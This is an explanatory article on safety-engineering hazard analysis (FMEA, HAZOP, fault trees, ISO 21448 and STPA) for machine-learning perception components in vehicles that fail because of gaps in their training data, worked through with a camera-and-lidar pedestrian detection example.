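# Hazard identification for machine learning components that fail because of gaps in their training data

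## Data gaps and the assumptions of classical hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the branch of safety engineering that identifies how a system could cause harm and which failures of its parts would lead to that harm. Engineers developed its main methods from the late 1940s onwards for missiles, aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works, whose parts wear out, jam, leak or short-circuit. A machine learning component, such as a neural network that finds people in camera images, can fail even when nothing in it is broken. It learns its behaviour from examples, so its output may be wrong in situations the examples left out.

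A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. A car that does not slow down for a person in its path is in a hazardous state even if the person jumps clear. *Risk* combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A *failure* is an event in which a component does not do what the system requires of it, and a *failure mode* is a particular way of failing, such as a valve sticking open rather than shut. A *fault* is a defect inside the component, such as a cracked seal or a mistyped line of code, that can cause a failure. Engineers can normally trace a failure in hardware or conventional software to a fault, but a learned component can fail without having a fault in this sense.

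### Three ways of searching for causes

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists each component's failure modes and works forward to their effects on the system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) illustrates the method with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of one in a thousand. Experience with this type of amplifier suggests that 90% of failures are opens, 5% are shorts, and 28 other modes share the remaining 5%. If one amplifier fails open, the other still carries the signal, but a short in either one always disables the system. The analyst cannot rule out that the 28 other modes would also disable it, and so counts them all as critical. The probability that a single failure disables the system is then 2 in 10,000, a tenth of what it would be if every amplifier failure were counted as critical. FMEA considers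 one failure at a time, so it does not cover the case in which both amplifiers fail open.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers meant the system to do. The technique originated in the process industries, and its international standard is IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). A team from several disciplines divides the system into parts and states the *design intent* of each, meaning the range of behaviour the designers want from it. The team then applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "other than" and "late" to the properties of each part. For example, applying "no" to the flow of coolant gives the deviation "no coolant flows", and the team asks how that could happen and what would follow. Guide words prompt the specialists' imagination, but IEC acknowledges that the study relies on their intuition and good judgement. The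 team mainly finds and records problems, and leaves solving them for later.

Fault tree analysis works backward from one undesired event of the whole system, the *top event*. The analyst asks what could cause it, then what could cause those causes, down to *basic events* that need no further analysis. Logic gates join the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the gate's inputs occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Bell Laboratories devised the method in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. NASA reports that three trees, one for each kind of unwanted launch or ignition, gave a complete overview of that system. The standard account is the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and which NASA's handbook updates.

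### A small tree and its arithmetic

Take a machine with a main cooling pump and a backup pump, where the backup runs on its own power supply. The top event is "cooling lost". It sits above an AND gate with two inputs: the main pump fails (A), and the backup is unavailable. The second input is itself the output of an OR gate, whose inputs are a failure of the backup pump (B) and a failure of its power supply (C). In logical notation,

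cooling lost = A AND (B OR C).

A *minimal cut set* is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, {A, B} and {A, C}. All three failures together would also stop the cooling, but that set is not minimal, because it would still be enough without B or without C.

Suppose that over one year A has a probability of 0.01, B of 0.02 and C of 0.01. The OR gate gives 0.02 + 0.01 − (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0298, where the subtraction avoids double-counting cases in which both B and C occur. The AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.0298 = 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000. Analysts usually simplify the calculation by adding the probabilities of the cut sets, which gives 0.0002 + 0.0001 = 0.0003. This slightly overestimates the probability, which in safety work is better than underestimating it.

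An analyst who uses this calculation assumes that the ways each component can fail are known. Leaving a cause out of the tree amounts to giving it a probability of zero. NASA states in its handbook that the faults in a tree are "not exhaustive" and include only those the analyst judges realistic. It also warns that a calculated probability of one in a billion or less generally means that the analyst has overlooked a likelier route to the top event.

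The figures for A, B and C must also be stable. They come from records of similar pumps and power supplies, and they apply to this machine only if it operates under similar conditions.

Finally, the multiplication at the AND gate assumes that the two failures are independent. In general, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the analyst can replace P(B given A) with P(B) only if a failure of the main pump does not change the chance that the backup fails. If the backup failed whenever the main pump did, the probability of losing cooling would be 0.01, more than thirty times the calculated figure. Where two components share a weakness, such as a defect from the same production batch, the analyst should enter it in the tree as a *common cause*. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018), researchers at Siemens and Bosch, report in *Model-based Reliability and Safety* that duplicating part of the tree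 to model a redundant channel made the work easier in one industrial case study, but they advise against doing so without a precise analysis for common causes.

### Two networks in place of two pumps

For example, a road vehicle might detect pedestrians with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing laser pulses. One neural network searches the camera images for pedestrians, and another searches the lidar's point cloud. Each sensor and its network form a *channel*, one of several redundant paths to the same function. The vehicle brakes if either network reports a pedestrian in its path, so it fails to detect a pedestrian only if both networks do.

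Excluding the brakes and wiring, the fault tree for "the vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian in its path" has one AND gate and one minimal cut set, in which the camera and lidar networks both miss the pedestrian. An FMEA of the camera network alone would class a missed detection as harmless, just as it does the open amplifier. These analyses treat the vehicle like the pumps, but its networks come to fail in a different way than pumps do.

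Engineers build such a network by showing it many labelled examples and adjusting its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels, without writing down what a pedestrian looks like. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify the component's correct functioning, and that specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of camera image and lidar point cloud. When an input falls between the training examples, safety depends on the network interpolating sensibly.

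A system's operating domain, called the operational design domain in standards, is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A *data gap* is a part of that domain for which the training data are absent or too few for the component to learn the required behaviour. A *data-gap failure* is a wrong output that occurs because the input falls in a data gap. Not every gap produces failures, since a network sometimes produces correct outputs for kinds of input absent from its training data.

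By this definition a gap lies inside the operating domain. One of NASA's ground rules for fault tree analysis is to leave out conditions beyond those for which the component was designed. If the manufacturer has cleared the vehicle for snowy nights, this rule does not justify leaving them out, even if the training set contains none. A gap can also contain some examples. The National Academies note that learning methods favour common cases and make more mistakes on rare ones, so the network may learn very little from a handful of examples among millions.

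A camera network can miss a pedestrian for other reasons that look the same from the roadside. Suppose the person it misses uses a wheelchair.

| Cause | What an investigator would find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data gap | Few or no wheelchair users in the training data | Collect examples and retrain |
| Wrong labels | Wheelchair users in the data, but without a box marking them as people | Correct the labels and retrain |
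| Sensor fault | A cracked lens that blurs the image | Repair the camera |
| Coding error | Software that swaps the colours before the image reaches the network | Correct the code |
| Deliberate attack | A sticker or pattern that someone designed to fool the network | Security measures and training against such patterns |

The categories are less distinct than they appear in the table. The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background, and they list such spurious correlations separately from gaps. Yet a classifier still relies on snow after training only if the data contain few bears without snow or few dogs with it, which is a gap in the combinations of animal and background. Poor visibility differs from a data gap because, when a distant figure in fog leaves almost no trace in the image, more training data cannot restore what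 the camera did not record. A rough test for a gap is whether adding correctly labelled examples of the condition and retraining would remove the error. The test is rough because retraining also changes the network's behaviour elsewhere.

### Where the chance comes from

A relay that has closed ten thousand times may stick on the next attempt even though nothing visible has changed. By contrast, a network whose weights no longer change usually returns the same answer for the same input, apart from small variations when a processor adds numbers in a different order or when the designers have built in some randomness. If it misses a wheelchair user in a particular image, it will normally do so again when given that image, and so will the copy in every other vehicle of the model.

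Misses are random only because the inputs are random. Training determines the function m(x), which equals 1 if the network misses the pedestrian in input x and 0 if it does not. Let p(x) be the probability that a pedestrian encounter presents input x, which depends on the streets where the network is used. The probability of a miss is then the sum of p(x) × m(x) over all possible inputs.

A modeller can legitimately assign a probability to a component that behaves deterministically. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate this with two planets orbiting each other. Newton's laws predict exactly where each planet will be, while a long record of observations gives the probability of finding one in a given region of space. Both models describe the planets correctly, so the modeller chooses the one that suits the purpose, which for a fault tree is the probabilistic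 model.

The choice does affect the assumption of stable rates, because a network's failure probability depends on both the network and its surroundings. If the vehicle moves from a suburb to the streets around a hospital, it will meet more wheelchair users, and its probability of a missed detection may rise even though the software is unchanged. The National Academies report that this problem often occurs when medical imaging systems trained on data from a university hospital are used at a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

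### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), sets out the car industry's vocabulary for failures without faults. It covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems are free of faults, while the older ISO 26262 series deals with faults in those systems. The introduction to ISO 21448 singles out functions that use machine learning as a relevant case.

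The central term in ISO 21448 is *functional insufficiency*, a weakness in the specification or performance of a function. For example, the specification may omit an uncommon road sign, or a sensor may have limited range. An insufficiency has no effect until it is activated by a *triggering condition*, a specific condition of the driving scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception, and the triggering condition is whatever in the scene caused the mistake.

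In the two-channel vehicle, the camera network's inability to recognise wheelchair users is a functional insufficiency, and a wheelchair user in the vehicle's path is the triggering condition. The data gap is a property of the training set, and it causes the insufficiency in the finished network. Since the lidar network may still detect the person, the camera network's insufficiency leads to a hazard only in combination with an insufficiency in the lidar channel. ISO calls this a *multiple-point* functional insufficiency.

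ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies, such as a network's blind spot, as systematic faults, meaning faults in the design that every copy shares. It covers them in a separate standard for a practical reason. Analysts using ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for departures from it, so the standard's measures do not cover a system that is dangerous even when it does exactly what its developers built it to do. Deliberate attacks fall under a third standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

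### Three kinds of uncertainty

An analyst who wants to put a data gap into a fault tree may be uncertain about it in different ways, which call for different remedies. Gansch and Adee of Bosch distinguish three kinds of uncertainty and illustrate them with a camera designed to classify only cars and pedestrians. In this hypothetical example, 60% of the objects in view are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else.

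*Aleatory* uncertainty is chance variation. Even if the developers knew the three percentages exactly, they could not know what the next object will be, and within that model further study would not help.

*Epistemic* uncertainty is a lack of data about a known quantity. The developers know that the classifier sometimes misclassifies pedestrians but not how often. Gansch and Adee represent this by assigning 5% of the outcomes for a real pedestrian to an undecided state, "car or pedestrian". This state represents what the analysts have yet to learn about the classifier's performance and is never an actual output of the classifier. More observations reduce that 5%.

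*Ontological* uncertainty concerns things missing from the model. Reducing it requires studying the domain again and enlarging the model; watching more cars and pedestrians does not help. The 10% assigned to other objects allows for such things in the calculation, but the figure is an assumption. The second and third kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart, and the paper suggests using surprise at new behaviour as an informal guide.

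A classical fault tree handles chance variation well because it works with probabilities, and an analyst can attach a range to a probability that is poorly known. But it has no natural way to represent an event that nobody has thought of. Gansch and Adee therefore prefer Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes feeding into it. They acknowledge that the table grows exponentially with the number of nodes feeding into it, and that someone has to supply every entry.

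Whether the next pedestrian the two-channel vehicle encounters uses a wheelchair is a matter of chance. The share of encounters that involve wheelchair users and the rate at which each network misses them are identified quantities whose values are unknown, but the manufacturer can estimate them by counting and testing. If no one on the team has thought of a kind of pedestrian, the manufacturer cannot count or test for it until someone adds it to the list.

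## Tracing system hazards to outputs of the learned component

The analyst first lists the vehicle-level hazards, then identifies which outputs of the camera and lidar networks could contribute to each. Starting from the networks would produce a long list of errors with no way to tell which ones matter.

### Naming the hazards

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) warns against naming a component in a hazard, because a hazard is a state of the whole system. An analyst who lists "brake failure" as a hazard has named only one possible cause and may overlook the others. The handbook also suggests merging hazards if the list grows beyond about seven to ten.

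"The camera network has low accuracy" describes a component without specifying what the vehicle does as a result, so it is not a hazard either.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a hazard workshop for SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that its developers run only in a simulator. The workshop identified two hazards. The system can fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it can brake when it should not, which the developers call ghost braking. They rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high but noted that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

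Both hazards apply to the two-channel vehicle, and several kinds of network output could contribute to them.

| Output of one network | Vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian in its path | Vehicle brakes hard with nobody in its path |
|---|---|---|
| No report of a person in the path | Contributes if the other network also gives no usable report | No contribution |
| Person in the path, reported as standing beside it | Contributes if the other network also gives no usable report | No contribution |
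| Report of a person where there is none | No contribution | Sufficient alone |
| Person beside the path, reported as standing in it | No contribution | Sufficient alone |

The second network protects against missed pedestrians but adds another source of ghost braking, because one report is enough to trigger braking. An analyst who looked only at missed pedestrians would overlook the added ghost braking.

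The analyst also needs some evidence that the list of hazardous situations is complete. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) suggests comparing it with a typology of pre-crash situations from the US road safety agency. The typology covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, so the other 0.6% could serve as an estimate of what the list leaves out. The paper points out that this assumes data on crashes by human drivers also apply to automated vehicles. The assumption is doubtful for failures caused by data gaps, since few human drivers would fail to recognise a wheelchair user as a person.

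### One missed frame and a run of missed frames

A detector produces an output for each camera frame, and its accuracy is an average over many frames. SMIRK processes 10 frames per second and operates at speeds of up to 70 km/h. At that top speed, the car travels just under 2 metres between frames. If the network misses a pedestrian in one frame but detects them in the next, braking starts a tenth of a second late. After five missed frames in a row, the car has travelled almost 10 metres without braking, which may be the whole distance to the pedestrian.

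SMIRK's developers therefore set requirements for sequences as well as averages. On average, the network must have an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

Average miss rates are not enough, because two networks with the same average can differ greatly in how often they miss a pedestrian several times in a row. Suppose two networks each miss pedestrians in 7% of frames. In the first, misses are independent from frame to frame, so the probability of missing a pedestrian five times in a row is 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million. The second recognises 93% of pedestrians in every frame and the other 7% in none, so its probability of five misses in a row is 7%, about 40,000 times higher.

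A data gap tends to produce errors that repeat from frame to frame, because a person who uses a wheelchair in one frame still uses it in the next. Salay and colleagues similarly distinguish position errors due to rain or snow, which they treat as independent between frames, from errors due to the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which recur for as long as that surface causes the problem.

Their name for what the analyst should look for is a *hazardous misperception pattern*. It pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of wrong outputs that would cause hazardous behaviour in that scenario. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left at an intersection. If it fails to detect an oncoming vehicle over several frames, or misjudges its position, it may start the turn and cause a collision. The same errors would be harmless if the oncoming vehicle were far away. The probability of a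 crash that comes about in this way is the product of three factors:

P(scenario) × P(pattern given scenario) × P(crash given scenario and pattern).

Changing the network mainly affects the second factor. To measure the network's contribution, Salay and colleagues count only the frame errors that belong to the pattern, such as misses within 20 metres, and ignore harmless errors. The analyst can estimate the third factor in simulation by inserting the wrong outputs into randomly chosen drives and counting how many end in a crash. If that is too laborious, the analyst can set the factor to 1, which is a conservative assumption.

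### Accurate outputs that are still hazardous

Correct outputs can contribute to hazards, so an analyst who looks only for wrong outputs will miss some hazards. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) classifies all outputs that can contribute to a hazardous state. An output is *accurate* if it lies within set bounds around the correct or optimal value, and *with error* otherwise. Performance is *expected* if it matches what the developers required and observed during validation, and *unexpected* if they neither anticipated it nor observed it during validation. Combining the two distinctions gives four *hazard contribution modes*.

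| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane detector correctly locates lane markings that are no longer valid |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car steers out of its lane |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewarded, where the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
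| Unexpected with error | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

In the lane-marking case, a network finds the markings and estimates the car's distance from them, and a steering function uses these estimates to keep the car in its lane. Road workers have moved the lanes and removed the old lines, but traces of the old lines are still visible. The developers did not consider removed markings when they assembled the training data. The network detects the trace of an old line as a marking and gives the correct distance to it. The steering function then follows a lane that no longer exists, and the car moves into the neighbouring lane.

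A test that compares the network's output with the position of each visible line would count this output as correct, even though it is wrong when compared with the position of the lane now in force. The scheme of Smith and colleagues allows for this because the reference for accuracy need not be the system's requirements. The choice of reference also affects the remedy. If annotators label old lines in the same way as valid ones, adding images of roadworks to the training data will not help until the developers change the labelling rules.

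The case counts as expected because the expected and accurate mode can arise when safety analysts know that a condition contributes to a hazard but the developers have not allowed for it in training. Smith and colleagues think developers can largely prevent expected modes through better data, training objectives and tests. For unexpected modes, they rely more on monitoring in operation, fallback functions and redundancy. Whether a mode is expected depends partly on what the team has thought of. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothing at night is easy to foresee, and once the team lists such pedestrians, it can collect data on them.

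A hazard contribution mode by definition contributes to a hazard, even if nothing has failed, whereas many of the failure modes in an FMEA are harmless. Smith and colleagues intend the modes to supplement FMEA. They describe them as a guide to systematic thinking and do not claim that they are complete. They support the scheme with examples but have not tested whether analysts who use it find more hazards.

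### Are learned components ordinary software?

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argue that the failure analysis of a learned component need not differ from that of other software. They accept that such components can have their own kinds of faults, in the network structure, the learning algorithm or the training set. But these faults can only make the component give an incorrect output for some inputs, which is also how most ordinary software fails. They conclude that ISO 26262's existing recommendations for failure analysis apply, and that only the search for faults needs new tools, such as methods for tracing misclassifications to bad training data.

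They also treat some supposedly special faults as conventional ones. For example, if a neuron in a running network randomly changes its connections, the cause is a fault in the software that runs the network.

The same paper gives the main counterargument. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour completely and then verify the finished component against the specification. A training set does not meet this assumption because it is incomplete, and a complete specification may be impossible to write. Nobody has a set of rules that picks out all pedestrians and nothing else, and there is evidence that people need examples as well as rules for such categories. Engineers can still specify some properties. For instance, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall would filter out some false detections.

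The lack of a specification limits which standard safety techniques can be used. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units do not apply to learned components at all.

The argument from ordinary software holds for classifying wrong outputs. People can usually tell whether an image shows a pedestrian even though they cannot define one, so "missed detection" and "false detection" are usable failure modes for both networks and hand-written programs. The argument is weaker where the labels differ from what the system needs, as with the lane markings. It is also of little help in finding causes, because a programmer can compare code with its specification, but nobody can tell from a network's weights which pedestrians it will miss. The analyst can therefore keep the conventional categories of output but has to look for the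 causes in the training data.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) add in *What's Really Different with AI?* that people often blame machine learning for difficulties that arise because developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet on the road, whether they write its software by hand or train it. Other problems are specific to learned components, such as wrong labels in the training set or poor coverage of the possible inputs. The first kind of problem calls for a better description of the vehicle's surroundings and required behaviour, without which collecting more images may not solve it.

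### Starting from driving situations

Car manufacturers usually begin with the hazard analysis and risk assessment of ISO 26262. The team combines a malfunction with a driving situation and rates the result for severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3, where C3 means that people can hardly prevent the harm). Together, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Low combinations are labelled QM (quality management), which means the standard sets no special safety requirements.

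Manufacturers already use this procedure, and it shows them which hazards deserve the most effort. If the two-channel vehicle drives in a city without an attentive driver, the team might rate a failure to brake for a pedestrian S3, E4 and C3, which gives level D.

The exposure rating can mislead an analyst looking for data gaps, because situations missing from training data are often rare. Suppose the team assesses wheelchair users on snowy nights as a separate situation and rates the exposure E1. The level falls from D to A, although the severity and controllability have not changed. A team that divides pedestrian encounters finely enough could give a low level to every condition in which the networks are weak. It is safer to rate pedestrian encounters as a whole and treat wheelchairs and snow as conditions within them.

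*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) works through a related case. A hands-off driving function is meant only for motorways, but the perception system mistakes a similar road nearby for a motorway. The function offers to take over, and the driver accepts. The Qualcomm researchers rate the situation S2, E2 and C2, which leads to the label QM, and give the driver's continuing responsibility as a reason. But ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk for any scenario with severity and controllability ratings above zero, regardless of exposure. A learned component labelled QM can therefore still contribute to a hazard. The example does not establish how large the risk is, because the researchers assume that it exceeds the acceptable limit.

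### Starting from the vehicle's behaviour

Nolte and colleagues recommend describing hazardous behaviour before considering what might cause it. In their hypothetical case study, an automated vehicle approaches a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. Nolte and colleagues trace the problem in these steps:

1. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane at a speed that leaves too little time to brake.
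2. The resulting event is a collision with the pedestrian, so the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users.
3. The functional insufficiency is that the vehicle cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. Behind it lies a gap in the specification, which does not mention hidden areas that may contain people.
4. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in a hidden area.
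5. If the vehicle uses learned components for perception and decisions, the training data must include hidden areas with labels that mark them.

In this scenario, the vehicle would be driving too fast even if the detector correctly reported every visible pedestrian. An analyst who started from missed detections might never reach the fifth step, because a pedestrian the sensor could not see does not normally count as a missed detection.

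This approach also lets the team postpone decisions about technology. The description of hazardous behaviour stays the same whether the cause is a broken sensor, a sensor's limited range or a gap in the training data, so one analysis can serve several standards. The steps from behaviour to data are less developed. Nolte and colleagues call their study a rough textual example and say that no comprehensive method connected to the needs of AI exists yet. Labelled data would not be enough in this case either, because the vehicle also needs a rule for slowing down near places where someone might be hidden.

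### Accidents in which no component fails

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. The analyst identifies the losses and hazards and draws the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller issues commands, receives feedback and relies on a *process model*, its internal representation of what it controls. The analyst then looks for *unsafe control actions*, commands that would lead to a hazard in some context, and for *causal scenarios* that explain how those actions could occur.

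The method is a response to accidents in which every component met its requirements. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. The leg sensors normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software treated the signals as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas argue that methods which divide a system into parts and combine the probabilities of their failures cannot find such causes. Those methods assume that the parts are independent, behave in the system as they do alone, and do not affect one another indirectly, such as through feedback loops.

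For the two-channel vehicle, the main control action is the command to brake. The controller behaves unsafely if it does not give this command when a pedestrian is in the path, gives it when nobody is there, gives it too late or ends it too soon. Suppose both networks detect a pedestrian and the vehicle starts to brake, but the person then passes behind a van parked at the edge of the lane. The networks correctly report no visible pedestrian, and the controller releases the brakes just before the person reappears. A list of detection failures would not include this case, but an analyst who considers braking that ends too soon has a good chance of finding it.

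Leveson and Thomas also state that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP found, and many others, at much lower cost. The handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for some of these comparisons and gives no details, so the claim needs independent support. The accidents alone show the narrower point that a list of component failures can leave out important causes.

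The control diagram does not by itself explain why a network misses wheelchair users. An explanation such as "the controller does not brake because its process model shows an empty road" gives the developers nothing to correct. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) includes flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes that STPA can help to anticipate. For a learned component, many of these lie in the training data. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, and only two covered development as well as operation. Qi and colleagues argue that observing failures in operation is not enough, because the root causes may lie in data collection, training or network design.

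Their extended version, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for the stages of development and for the layers inside the network. They applied it to an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error in simulation, where a formula called the reward function scores its actions. Ordinary STPA identified the unsafe action "does not provide the correct action signal". DeepSTPA traced possible causes to the developers, who might have designed an incomplete reward function or chosen wrong training settings. Qi and colleagues judge their extended method more comprehensive but also more difficult and costly, based on a comparison with an earlier analysis of a braking system. The comparison does not show that the additional findings would have prevented accidents.

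*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) takes a similar approach to systems built on language models. It treats data scientists' changes to a model as a control action and checks whether the action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or too short. The same check works for collecting training images for the two-channel vehicle. The team might never collect images of wheelchair users, might collect them only after the vehicles have started driving near a hospital, or might stop collecting images at the end of summer and have none of people in snow.

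For a single braking function, a team can reasonably start from the vehicle's behaviour and use ISO 26262 ratings to decide what to work on first. STPA is more useful when several controllers can brake or steer, or when a driver and an automated function share control, because the danger then comes from how their actions combine. With either approach, the team should trace each scenario that involves a network's output to a condition in the scene and to the data that represent that condition.

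## Listing deviations and conditions with HAZOP and FMEA

To trace hazards in this way, the analyst needs two lists. The first covers the scene and the sensing chain, from the street lamp to the camera's electronics, and records what the vehicle could meet, such as snow at night. The second covers data collection, labelling and training, and records what the developers could have left out, such as recordings made after the end of summer. The analyst needs both lists to identify data gaps, because the training data may represent a difficult condition well, and a condition missing from the data may lie outside the operating domain.

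### Working through the scene

In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology compiled a long list of the first kind. *CV-HAZOP* applies HAZOP to computer vision as a whole. They preferred HAZOP to FMEA and fault trees because it has guide words and because a team can start one knowing little about the system. They use "hazard" to mean a circumstance that makes a vision algorithm lose information. Most of their entries would be possible triggering conditions in ISO 21448's terms.

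Their procedure has five steps:

1. Model the system as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, reflects off objects and reaches a camera, whose data go to an algorithm. Information can disappear at every stage.
2. Divide the model into *locations*. There are seven: the light sources, the medium, the single object, the interplay of several objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.
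3. Choose *parameters* that describe each location. Those of the medium are its transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The seven locations have 52 parameters in total.
4. Choose guide words. Seven are standard ones such as "no", "less" and "part of". Ten more concern space and time, such as "close", "spatial periodic" and "faster".
5. Combine every guide word with every parameter, and write down what the combination could mean, what would follow from it, and how it would harm the algorithm's output.

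For example, "no" applied to an object's texture means the object has no texture and looks uniform in the image, so an algorithm that matches points between two images finds nothing to match on it. "Spatial periodic" applied to objects' positions means identical objects in a regular row, which the algorithm may confuse with one another.

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. Several contributors worked through the same combinations and compared results, with at least three authors covering each location. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, and the final list had 947 entries. In the magazine *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger write that the work took nine computer vision experts one year. Later excerpts include entry numbers as high as 1265, so the list may have grown past a thousand, or the numbering may have gaps.

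An analyst of the two-channel vehicle could use the same procedure to fill in rows like these:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Condition | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources, number | No | Pedestrian on an unlit road | Person barely visible outside the headlight beam | Little effect, because lidar supplies its own light |
| Medium, particles | More | Heavy snowfall | Flakes hide parts of the person | Flakes reflect some of the pulses |
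| Object, reflectance | Less | Dark coat | Little contrast with the road | Fewer pulses may return |
| Objects, position | Part of | Parked car in front of the person's legs | Only the upper body visible | Only the upper body in the point cloud |
| Object, shape | As well as | Person pushing a bicycle | Outlines of person and bicycle merge | Points of person and bicycle merge |

In the last row, unlike the others, the sensors may record the scene perfectly, for example when a wheelchair user appears in clear daylight. A list built around lost information can easily omit such cases, so for a learned detector the team should add parameters that describe people, such as posture, body size, clothing, mobility aids and whatever they carry or push.

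### How difficult the listed conditions are

Zendel and colleagues tried out their list on stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points in the images of two cameras. Six experts judged 552 of the 947 entries inapplicable and another 106 impossible to check from images alone. Of the remaining 289 entries, 34 appeared in one widely used indoor dataset, 57 in its successor and 76, about a quarter, in KITTI, a dataset of road scenes.

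The team then marked the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. The proportion of wrong pixels in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the proportion in the whole image. Both ends of that range come from KITTI, where fewer than half of the pixels have a reference measurement. In the two indoor datasets, the range was 1.15 to 1.97. Boxes of the same size at random positions had roughly the same error as the whole image, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain their higher error.

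KITTI's reference measurements come from a laser scanner, and Zendel and colleagues note that reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials disturb the scanner too. The analyst should therefore work out the lidar column for each condition and not assume that lidar works well wherever the camera performs poorly.

*Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, a follow-up by Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, checked five families of datasets against 117 more precise entries. The analysts found 48 of the entries in at least one dataset and 50 in none. The missing ones include a cloud of pollen or leaves that obscures the whole scene, dried mud on one lens and a crack across the lens. Images that contained a listed condition were concentrated among the hardest images for every algorithm tested, one of which used a neural network.

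These results support using the list to choose difficult tests. They do not show how often a pedestrian detector would fail, because none of the algorithms detected pedestrians. The analysts also preferred images in which a condition was especially pronounced, so milder cases may be easier. The results also do not show whether a condition is difficult because of a gap in the training data. The team can find that out only by checking the training data against the list.

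### Guide words for what the vehicle believes

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, apply guide words further along the chain, to the *world model*, which is the vehicle's internal representation of its surroundings. The software that plans the vehicle's movements has to treat this representation as true because it has no other source to check it against. They call a serious mismatch between the world model and reality a *hazardous internal system state*.

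They dropped "before" and "after" from the eleven standard HAZOP guide words, because safety depends on what the world model contains and not on the order in which the system identified it. They use "reverse" for a value with the wrong sign, since it would literally mean data flowing back into the sensor. They added "intermittent" because they had seen this failure in real vehicles. The table applies the resulting ten guide words to pedestrians.

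| Guide word | Deviation in the world model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | A relevant element is missing | No report of a person in the lane |
| More | Several elements too many | Reflections in a shop window appear as extra people |
| Less | Several elements too few | Two people reported from a group of five |
| As well as | An element that does not exist | A person reported where there is only a shadow |
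| Part of | An element of the scene is missing | No report of a person half hidden by a tree |
| Other than | Wrong class | A wheelchair user reported as street furniture |
| Reverse | Wrong sign | A person entering the lane reported as leaving it |
| Early | Report sooner than safety requires | Needless braking for someone far away |
| Late | Report too late for a safe response | A report with only a few metres left to brake |
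| Intermittent | Element or class changes between images | A person who is a pedestrian in one frame and a bicycle in the next |

Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that the first five overlap and might reduce to "missed" and "false". The timing words add more. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The system identified her only 1.2 seconds before impact, which Molloy and McDermid class as "late", and had repeatedly changed its classification of her, which they class as "intermittent". With each change the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path properly. An analyst who counted only frames with no detection could have overlooked this failure.

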